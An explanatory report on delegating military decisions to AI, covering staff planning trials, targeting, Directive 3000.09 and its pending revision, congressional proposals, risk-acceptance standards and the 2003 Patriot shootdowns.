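# Delegating military decisions to AI: who accepts the risk, and how wargames and models could measure an advantage

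## Military decisions and the part AI can play in them

Commanders and their staffs make military decisions, from a brigade's plan of defence to the release of a single weapon. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades. More recently they have added large language models, AI systems that read and write text, which can draft orders, summarise intelligence reports and propose plans. Some of this software only prepares material for an officer, while some is used for delegation, which means that it makes or settles a decision that a person with command authority would otherwise make. Most of the published evidence is American, though Australia and NATO publish relevant doctrine.

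### Command, control and delegation to people

Command is the legal authority that a commander holds over subordinates by rank or appointment. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) lists its elements as authority, responsibility, decision-making and leadership. Only an individual can hold command, not a headquarters or a committee. Control consists of the orders, reports, radio links and staff procedures through which a commander directs forces and learns what they are doing. The manual treats command as mostly art and control as mostly science, because control involves things a staff can measure, such as movement rates, fuel and weapons effects. Software has an obvious role in control, but its role in command is disputed.

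A commander can delegate authority to a subordinate but keeps the responsibility. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) states that commanders answer for what happens on their watch, whatever their personal knowledge, contribution or fault. Its example is a 2017 American raid in Yemen in which a serviceman died, the force lost an aircraft and civilians were among the casualties. General Joseph Votel, the head of US Central Command, told the Senate that he was responsible. Under doctrine, subordinates are also expected to answer to the commander for how they use delegated authority. Software cannot answer to anyone, so a commander who delegates to it keeps the responsibility but has no subordinate to hold to account.

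Armies routinely delegate decisions to people under a doctrine called mission command. A commander explains the intent and sets a goal, the resources and a time frame, then leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve the goal. The doctrine grew out of the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena, and Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, made it a working method. Moltke held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The officer on the spot usually knows more than the general staff does, and a commander who keeps intervening takes on more decisions than one person can handle.

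This works only where subordinates are competent, trust runs both ways and everyone understands the intent. The amount of delegation therefore varies. Australia's 2024 doctrine dropped mission command as the single model and placed command on a spectrum, from broad freedom to close prescription. A commander could in principle place a machine on that spectrum and can test its competence at a task, but shared understanding is harder to achieve. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) argue that a large force comes to act as one through the slow habits of a headquarters, such as repeating a concept, restating it and arguing over it in a group. They warn that attempts to add advanced technology often replace those habits. Their warning carries some weight because most of them work for the US Army's research laboratory.

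### From mission to order

A military staff turns a mission into an order through a fixed sequence of steps. The US Army's version has seven. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) follows much the same order. The staff starts with a directive from higher command, analyzes the mission, and then develops and compares candidate plans, called courses of action. The commander then makes a decision, and the staff writes the plan.

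A brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division put AI into much of this sequence during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Three of its staff officers described the work for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. The cycle began when the division's order arrived. Software extracted the tasks, limits and deadlines, and within an hour the brigade had sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing. (The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, put it at under half an hour, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026).)

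The next step was mission analysis, in which the staff works out what the task requires, what it has to assume and what could go wrong. A second tool produced a structured draft, and officers checked the tasks, assumptions and risks in it. Students at the US Marine Corps staff college seem to have found the same use for AI, since War on the Rocks reported that they used a language model more often in mission analysis than in the later steps.

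At the third step, developing courses of action, the brigade chose not to ask the software for concepts. The plans officer worked them out over a map with the commander and the operations officer. Bell explained that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The staff officers' reason was that a headquarters decides at this step what matters most, where to mass its forces and how much risk to take, and those judgments belong to the commander. A better model could remove Bell's objection but would not address the staff officers'.

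Other parts of the same army are less reluctant. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates and compares courses of action. Leaders can direct it by sketching on a shared map. Its developers took it to a large exercise in California in July 2026. They hope to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, though this is not yet a measured result.

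The staff then wargames each course of action in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. Software can supply the enemy's side. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) shows officers at the college in November 2025 reviewing an AI-generated enemy reaction before accepting it. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer used a tool to generate awkward questions, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early.

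After the comparison, the commander chooses and the staff writes the order. In the brigade, people made the choice, accepted the risk and signed the order, while software did much of the writing. The plans officer talked through the scheme for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed, and half an hour later the staff had a first draft in the correct format. Across the planning cycle, the tools also produced wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement), control measures that were not in the original order, and travel times that were wrong by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors. The officers thought that any one of them, in a published order, could have led troops to fire on their own side or miss a link-up, so even the clerical work in planning needs someone who knows the plan well enough to spot mistakes.

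### From detection to assessment

Targeting is the process of choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. Unlike in planning, authority comes from a visibly political source. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* starts with the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, and delegates control to the lowest level reasonably possible.

For targets that appear at short notice, American doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) uses the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and the U.S. Army targeting manual uses the same sequence. These steps are part of a longer cycle. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists its stages as the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission and a final assessment.

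*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a hypothetical example of where software could be used in targeting. To find targets, the software combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed unusual movement. It returns a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. Fixing a target means establishing exactly where and what it is. In a national note to NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, which has since been replaced, Italy put positive identification at this step for short-notice targets. Image recognition can propose an identification, and a wrong one will carry through every later step. Tracking means keeping sensors on the target, which software can do for many objects at once.

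Most of the judgment happens in the "target" step. In the invented case, an analyst asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. When new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only what is already on station. The software offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer have to weigh the risk of the target escaping against that harm. NATO's doctrine requires a legal assessment before any engagement, covering military necessity, the distinction between military and civilian objects, proportionality and precautions. Software may guide the weapon in the "engage" step. In the "assess" step, it can compare images from before and after the strike, and a person decides whether to strike again.

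A person authorises the strike in this hypothetical case, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", because the software has already determined which targets the commander sees, in what order and with which options. The case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a person's approval at the fifth step is weak evidence of who made the decision at the first.

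### Decision support, autonomy and the loop

A decision support system sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) excludes physical control from decision support, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds or steering a drone swarm. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous weapons but not decision support systems. Some products combine support with control. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations in which one assistant analyses intelligence, generates courses of action and sends commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle.

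With a human *in the loop*, the system does not act until someone approves, as with the commander who must authorise the strike in the invented case. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. The usual example is a warship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode. It detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself because an operator who had to approve each shot would often be too late. "In the loop" is also used for office work, as when an army officer quoted by Defence Industry Europe applies it to staff who check each AI-written product before it reaches a commander. Neither phrase specifies how much time or information the person has, so someone can formally be in the loop but able to do little except approve.

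The kind of decision matters as much as the person's place in the loop. Officers can check, rehearse or discard a plan before troops act on it, and subordinates will adapt it in any case. A strike cannot be undone, but strikes are numerous and fairly similar, and part of the problem is physics, so an armed force can build up a record of how often the software identified a target correctly or underestimated the damage.

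Political leaders make the decision to go to war. Each such decision is close to unique, and its outcome depends on what other people will do. Probasco and colleagues point out that even weather, which obeys known laws and is closely observed, can be predicted reliably only about a week ahead. Human choices in war are less well understood, less closely observed and harder to predict. They recall King Croesus, who asked an oracle about attacking Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. An AI system could earn trust across a thousand target identifications and still have no track record on whether to go to war.

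### The belief that faster deciding wins

Much of the enthusiasm for AI in headquarters rests on an idea from air combat. John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist, described a fight as a contest in which each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. A pilot who completes this cycle faster changes the situation before the opponent has finished reacting to the last change, so the opponent's decisions fit the real fight less and less. Western armies adopted this as a general account of war. Under the US Army's manual, forces should "make and implement effective decisions faster than enemy forces", and Japan's 2022 defence plan, which Probasco and colleagues quote, set a target of using AI to speed up decisions by 2027.

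*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes uses for AI at each stage of Boyd's decision loop. AI filters sensor data, highlights patterns, compares options and controls machines that respond in milliseconds. But Boyd cared most about orientation, the stage where experience, training and culture give the data meaning. If a staff misreads the enemy at that stage, deciding faster does not help. The article warns that models built on past data may narrow a commander's reading of the situation and the range of options considered.

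Units can use the time they save for purposes other than deciding faster than the enemy. The Fort Polk officers valued it because it left more room for thinking, and Bell said that the battalions used it to rehearse and add obstacles. Decision advantage is therefore better defined as deciding better, or soon enough to matter, compared with an opponent or with one's own older method.

### Games, simulations and exercises

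Armed forces cannot fight the same war twice to see which method was better, so they use substitutes such as wargames and models. People use these names loosely, but the substitutes differ in ways that determine what each can prove.

| | Who decides | What settles the outcome | What can be repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame | People, against an opponent, without real forces | An umpire, a set of rules or an AI system | The scenario, though players remember the last game |
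| Combat simulation | Analysts, who set the inputs and rules beforehand | A computer model | The whole run, many times, with one input changed |
| Live exercise | Commanders and troops, against an opposing force | Real time and terrain, with umpires or sensors to score the fire | Very little: weather, fatigue and the opponent all change |

In the Fort Polk rotation, a live exercise, the brigade's defence held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots. The brigade fought this battle only once, and nobody ran the same battle with a staff that had no AI.

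A wargame at the US Army's staff college shows how the categories mix. Officers made the moves and an AI system adjudicated them, deciding what happened after each one. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in one turn a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The AI left the battalion at 75 percent of its combat power and cut the enemy to 40 percent. The staff thought this was too optimistic. The AI attributed the result to air and artillery support, which the players had assumed would do little. They reran the turn, and the battalion ended at 65 percent with weaker artillery, 70 percent with weaker air support, and 55 percent with both weakened.

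The rerun suggests that the AI applied the tables in its reference documents in a consistent direction, and it exposed an assumption that the staff had not noticed. The organisers, who wrote the article, went further and took it as proof that the first answer was sound. But the rerun did not test whether real artillery would have had that effect, and Probasco and colleagues cite research that found few tactical or operational models had been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. The wording of the instructions also affected the results. When the officers described every friendly action in detail, the AI favoured their side, and a shorter prompt gave outcomes they judged more realistic.

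The brigade at Fort Polk let software draft its orders but did not let it work on courses of action. Another brigade might divide the work differently, and neither could tell from a single rotation whether it had chosen well. Armed forces have to decide how much authority to delegate to AI and how to tell whether delegating it helped.

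## How authority passes to a machine, and the rules that limit it

A commander can give a machine authority in advance, keep only a veto over its actions, or approve its proposals one at a time. Authority can also pass without anyone granting it, when software narrows the options before an officer sees them. A single strike may combine several of these. Software might pick a vehicle out of thousands of images, an officer might approve it as a target, and the munition might then home in on whichever vehicle in the area best matches the picture.

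### Four routes to delegation

Commanders of ships and missile batteries authorize fire against incoming missiles in advance. They decide what the system may fire at, for example anything that approaches faster than a certain speed and below a certain height, and set the sector and period in which it may fire. The crew checks that no friendly aircraft will cross the sector and switches the system on. The system then detects, classifies and fires without further human approval. People can change everything, including whether to use the weapon, until it is activated. After that they can only switch it off, and only if they notice a problem in time and the link still works.

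These limits are weak because they describe what a sensor can measure. A rule may use speed and height to identify an enemy missile, but other things can match it. American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An enemy who works out the rule can exploit it with decoys. The situation can also change after the commander sets the limits, and this is more likely over a long period or a large area. A commander therefore delegates much less authority to a gun that covers a few kilometres of sea for an hour than to a drone that searches a province for a day, even if both run the same recognition software.

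With a veto, the system announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the operator cancels it, so the veto depends on the operator having time to check. If checking a contact takes twenty seconds and a new one arrives every five, one operator can check only a quarter of them, and the system engages the rest without anyone having judged them. Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when jamming cuts its link to the operator. If it carries on, the veto turns into advance authority, and the enemy can choose when that happens by choosing when to jam.

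Requiring approval for each proposal reverses the default, so the system holds fire until the operator agrees. The operator can also refuse, wait or ask for another option. Under the same workload, the system would not engage three quarters of the contacts. That is safer for bystanders but could be fatal for a unit under attack, and it pushes the operator to approve faster. An operator who spends five seconds on each contact keeps up with the queue but no longer checks anything properly. Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes this worse. A list of approvals would not reveal the problem, so someone would have to log how long each decision took and how often the operator refused.

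At that point approval has become de facto delegation, because the person who formally decides lacks the time or information to do anything but approve. Filtering can have the same effect even when nobody is in a hurry. Suppose software reduces 10,000 detections to the twenty most likely missile launchers. An analyst can question each of the twenty, but nobody looks at the other 9,980, and if the launcher that matters ranked 300th, the analyst wouldn't know about it. To change the result, someone would have to change the threshold, the training data or the ranking rule, and engineers outside the chain of command may control those. A planning tool that offers a commander three courses of action and omits a fourth has a similar effect.

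Filtering is also the hardest route to trace. When a commander sets limits or an operator approves a target, the order or keystroke can be linked to a named person. A filter may take over part of a decision when an office buys the software or accepts its default settings, without any officer having agreed to the risk.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy covers the first three routes in some detail but barely addresses filtering. The Pentagon first issued rules on autonomy in weapons in 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

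The standard does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The directive never uses that phrase, and it lays down a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which by definition need nobody to approve each target. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Sayler reads the standard as requiring people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. Authority given in advance can therefore satisfy the directive, as when someone assesses the area and decides to launch a weapon that then operates by itself.

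The directive puts conditions on that authority. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time frame and area the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request more input. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and testers must try the weapon against opponents who adapt. The Department of Defense also acknowledges that some risk will remain. Officials must reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department specifies that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never engaging a target.

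How much scrutiny a weapon receives depends on who selects its targets. If an operator picks an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if software found, identified and prioritized the target and timed the shot. A missile sent after a tank column on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if the operator told it to destroy any tank of a certain model in the valley.

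An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The first review mostly covers the design and plans, including whether the targeting logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers must also have finished their review, and monitoring must be in place to detect changes in the weapon's data, surroundings and use.

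A flow chart helps officials tell whether a weapon needs this senior review. It asks four questions:

1. Does an earlier senior review already cover the weapon, or will units use it only as a semi-autonomous one?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, and does it defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against a sudden or mass attack?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, and does it defend a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle or vessel?
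4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against equipment?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. If every answer is no, the senior officials must review it, and the department may not develop or field it without their approval. A ship's close-in gun is exempt from the senior review because it defends a crewed ship against missiles under an operator's supervision. A drone that hunts for radars on its own over enemy territory needs the review, as does a new autonomous weapon that selects people as targets. Commanders may not put an exempt defensive weapon to another autonomous use without specific approval. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially.

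The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon. A separate AI tool that ranks targets for an officer is therefore exempt, no matter how much the ranking influences the officer's decision. For the weapons it does cover, the directive sets no minimum time for a human decision. A semi-autonomous weapon whose operator approves a target every five seconds would avoid the senior review, while a slower autonomous weapon with tight limits might need it.

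When military need is urgent, any of the four officials who take part in these reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirement for senior approval and the checks that go with it. A waiver does not remove the standard of human judgment, the general testing rules or the duty to follow the law of war, because those are in other parts of the directive.

### Memorandum 11 and the update it ordered

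On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum's broader aim is to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, partly by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A Pentagon AI strategy from five months earlier also put speed first.

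The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. There is no reliable public report that the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The Pentagon could have changed the directive without announcing it. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence act for the 2024 budget year requires it to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but that briefing need not be public.

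The memorandum only roughly describes what a new version would contain. It calls for controllable AI systems, meaning ones that people can monitor and correct as needed. A veto would meet that definition, and an off switch might. The update must also respect the chain of command, defined as a succession of individuals, which excludes software. But the White House did not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." The paragraph on accountability makes commanders answerable for civil liberties and privacy but does not mention the use of force. The Pentagon may well keep the old standard, but the memorandum does not require it to.

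Outside analysts disagree about how far the revision should go. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking detection to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would probably bring much target filtering under the directive for the first time. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also calls for updated definitions but would keep their basic structure. A wide definition has a drawback, because three or four senior officials cannot review every change to every targeting program.

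A week after the memorandum appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and questioned whether anyone had properly analysed the risks behind a 90-day deadline (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He worried mainly that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that after an accident, a host government might withdraw the bases and overflight rights that the United States depends on, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident.

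In the letter, Gallego asked Hegseth six questions, including how the new directive would protect American troops from wrong recommendations by decision support systems as well as from autonomous weapons, and whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. Gallego wrote before there was any new text to criticise, but the memorandum's timetable supports the complaint about haste. The new weapons directive was due a month before the standard methods for testing AI, which agencies had 120 days to submit.

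### What Congress requires and what it may add

Congress has so far relied on reporting requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy. The act for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days whenever it waives the directive. The notice must be unclassified, though it can include a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver will last. Basumallik and colleagues also describe an earlier act that requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

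These duties require the Pentagon to tell Congress when officials bypass the directive, but they do not stop officials from rewriting it. If a new version exempted more weapons from senior review, the Pentagon would need fewer waivers and send Congress fewer notices.

In June 2026 several senators proposed laws to require a human role in military decisions. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Adam Schiff of California followed with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The Senate Armed Services Committee took most of its wording from a third bill, by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and added large parts of Kelly's. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Republican majority accepted this text in its draft defence act.

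The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specified more of what it requires. Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and end an engagement. Designers must include a fail-safe for manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. These requirements come closer to guaranteeing a veto than the 2023 directive, which allows some autonomous weapons to operate without an operator watching. They still would not require anyone to approve each target. The campaign group ARI (2026) had gone further, asking that members of the armed forces hold final authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

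The record-keeping could be the most useful part, because investigators could compare what the software proposed with what the operator did. Enforcement looks weaker, because the committee gave much of the testing work to the Pentagon's operational test office. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems.

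The House addressed de facto delegation more directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House provision on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for such systems, including those that help plan operations, develop targets or match weapons to them. The provision would cover the tools that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but requiring guidelines is much weaker than requiring approval. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December.

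### A new command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is building an organisation to field these weapons in large numbers while the rules remain unsettled. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct American operations. The Senate committee had proposed a somewhat similar command for robotics in June.

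A Pentagon memorandum of 30 November sets a timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command, whose mission is to work with industry to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in quantity (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the planners wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

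The published plan does not give the command power to approve weapons or relax the directive, but the command may still affect how the directive works. The armed services normally develop weapons and submit them for senior review, while combatant commands use them. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so one headquarters might propose a weapon, press for its approval and then use it. Special Operations Command already combines these roles. Such a headquarters would know its weapons well, but it would also have strong reasons to want them approved quickly.

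### The dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies AI can also limit what a commander may delegate to its models, through its contract or how it trains them. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disagreed over such limits on Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

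Anthropic's objection to surveillance concerns civil rights and would remain however good the models became, while its objection to autonomous weapons was partly about reliability, which testing could in principle settle. The Pentagon also had a serious argument, because an elected government answers to voters for its use of force and a supplier does not. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic's contract would have been stricter than American policy.

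Memorandum 11 requires agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or materially change a system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026). The memorandum does not name Anthropic, and its wording is broader than the firm's interpretation.

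### Other countries and the UN talks

Britain's position is close to the American one. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the weapon live or by setting its limits beforehand, so Britain too accepts authority given in advance. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not require people to approve each action.

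China has called for a ban on a narrow category of autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper for the UN talks lists five features of an "unacceptable" weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any stage of its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. If a weapon must have all five features to count, a working off switch would exclude it. The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers far more systems, but it requires a review rather than a ban.

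The UN talks are held by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They proceed by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In May 2025 the chair circulated a draft calling for human judgement and control suited to the context, which the American and British governments could both read as permitting authority given in advance. The negotiators were due to report to a review conference of the treaty in November 2026. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) found that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

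### Nuclear weapons

Governments have gone furthest in excluding AI from the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise covers the information a president relies on as well as the launch order. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

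The written American rules are less firm than these promises suggest. In October 2024 a framework accompanying National Security Memorandum 25 turned the 2022 promise into a prohibition for government agencies. Memorandum 11 rescinded Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The public text of Memorandum 11 does not mention nuclear weapons, although the memorandum also ordered a classified annex. Under the defence act for the 2025 budget year, it is still national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

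The Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association reports that the committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to also ban AI from nuclear targeting. Under the draft, software could therefore still help select targets.

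## Who accepts the risk, and why senior officers hesitate

A weapon or planning tool can pass every review and still get the wrong people killed. In risk acceptance, a named official formally takes responsibility for a known risk that engineers have not removed. Directive 3000.09 specifies which weapons need senior approval, but the work on each hazard follows an older procedure that engineers developed for equipment such as aircraft, ships and ammunition.

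### Signing for a known risk

The American procedure comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. The current, amended edition is the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). Engineers list the ways a system could cause harm and rate how bad each result could be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how likely it is. Any possible death counts as catastrophic. The two ratings together give a level of risk.

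| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Engineers then try to reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design, and rate what is left. An official must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a program manager, often a colonel, can accept a medium or low risk. A serious risk must be accepted by the executive who oversees a group of programs, and a high risk by the service's top acquisition official, usually a civilian. For serious and high risks, a representative of the future users must also agree. Local rules can differ. At a test complex in Tennessee, the U.S. Air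 Force (2026) lets the commander approve a high risk without consulting anyone outside, and two higher safety offices are told within five working days afterwards.

The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the appropriate official is willing to accept without further precautions. It sets no numerical limit, so the official's signature records one person's judgment.

Commanders make a separate risk decision before each operation. Their staff list what could go wrong on this mission, choose precautions and estimate the remaining risk. Greater remaining risk requires approval from a more senior commander. Suppose a program office has accepted the risk that a drone's recognition software mistakes farm vehicles for armoured ones in snow. A commander must then decide whether to use the drone in February, near a road full of refugees. That decision is sound only if the commander has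 been warned about the snow problem, and neither the program office's approval nor the commander's guarantees this.

### Why AI fits the grid badly

The grid requires a probability, and there usually isn't a reliable one for AI. The standard acknowledges that past data cannot give a failure rate for software as they can for hardware, so engineers also classify software by how much control it has. If it could kill and acts with no chance for anyone to intervene, they must analyse everything down to the code. If it only informs an operator's decision, they must examine its requirements and architecture and test it thoroughly, but need not analyse the code. A tool that ranks targets for an officer would probably get these less demanding checks. Under de facto delegation, its ranking would then determine the decision, even though the tool had been checked only as a source of advice.

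Testing can supply a probability, but it takes many trials. In the standard's example figures, a "remote" hazard occurs less than once in a thousand opportunities. To be 95 percent confident of that, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, wants new commercial models deployed within 30 days of their public release. To meet that deadline, the team would have to run about 100 trials a day without a failure, all in conditions that resemble the war the model will be used in.

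Risk acceptance for a test or fielding also applies to one specified configuration of hardware and software. If a supplier replaces the model, the signed acceptance no longer covers the software the unit is using. Engineers can often see which functions a small patch to conventional software affects and check those, but retraining a model can change any part of its behaviour.

Safety officials know about the problem. Green told a defence industry conference in 2023 that the standard had no guidance on AI and was under revision. DeLuca described a joint group's review of it in 2024, but the Air Force's rules of May 2026 still cited the 2023 edition. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* describes an Army safety office that wants to adapt the techniques and criteria for assessing risk. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying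 the Groundwork* (2025) describes work under Responsible AI Senior Officers, whose appointment makes it clearer whom to ask but doesn't supply the missing probability.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system shows what can happen to delegated authority after an accident. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator vetoes the shot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, thought the mode unsuitable for crowded airspace at lower altitudes, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. Crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because people could not respond to missiles fast enough,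 and the Army came out of the war trusting it.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile homing in on its radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Afterwards, commanders kept the automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before firing.

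About ten days later, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

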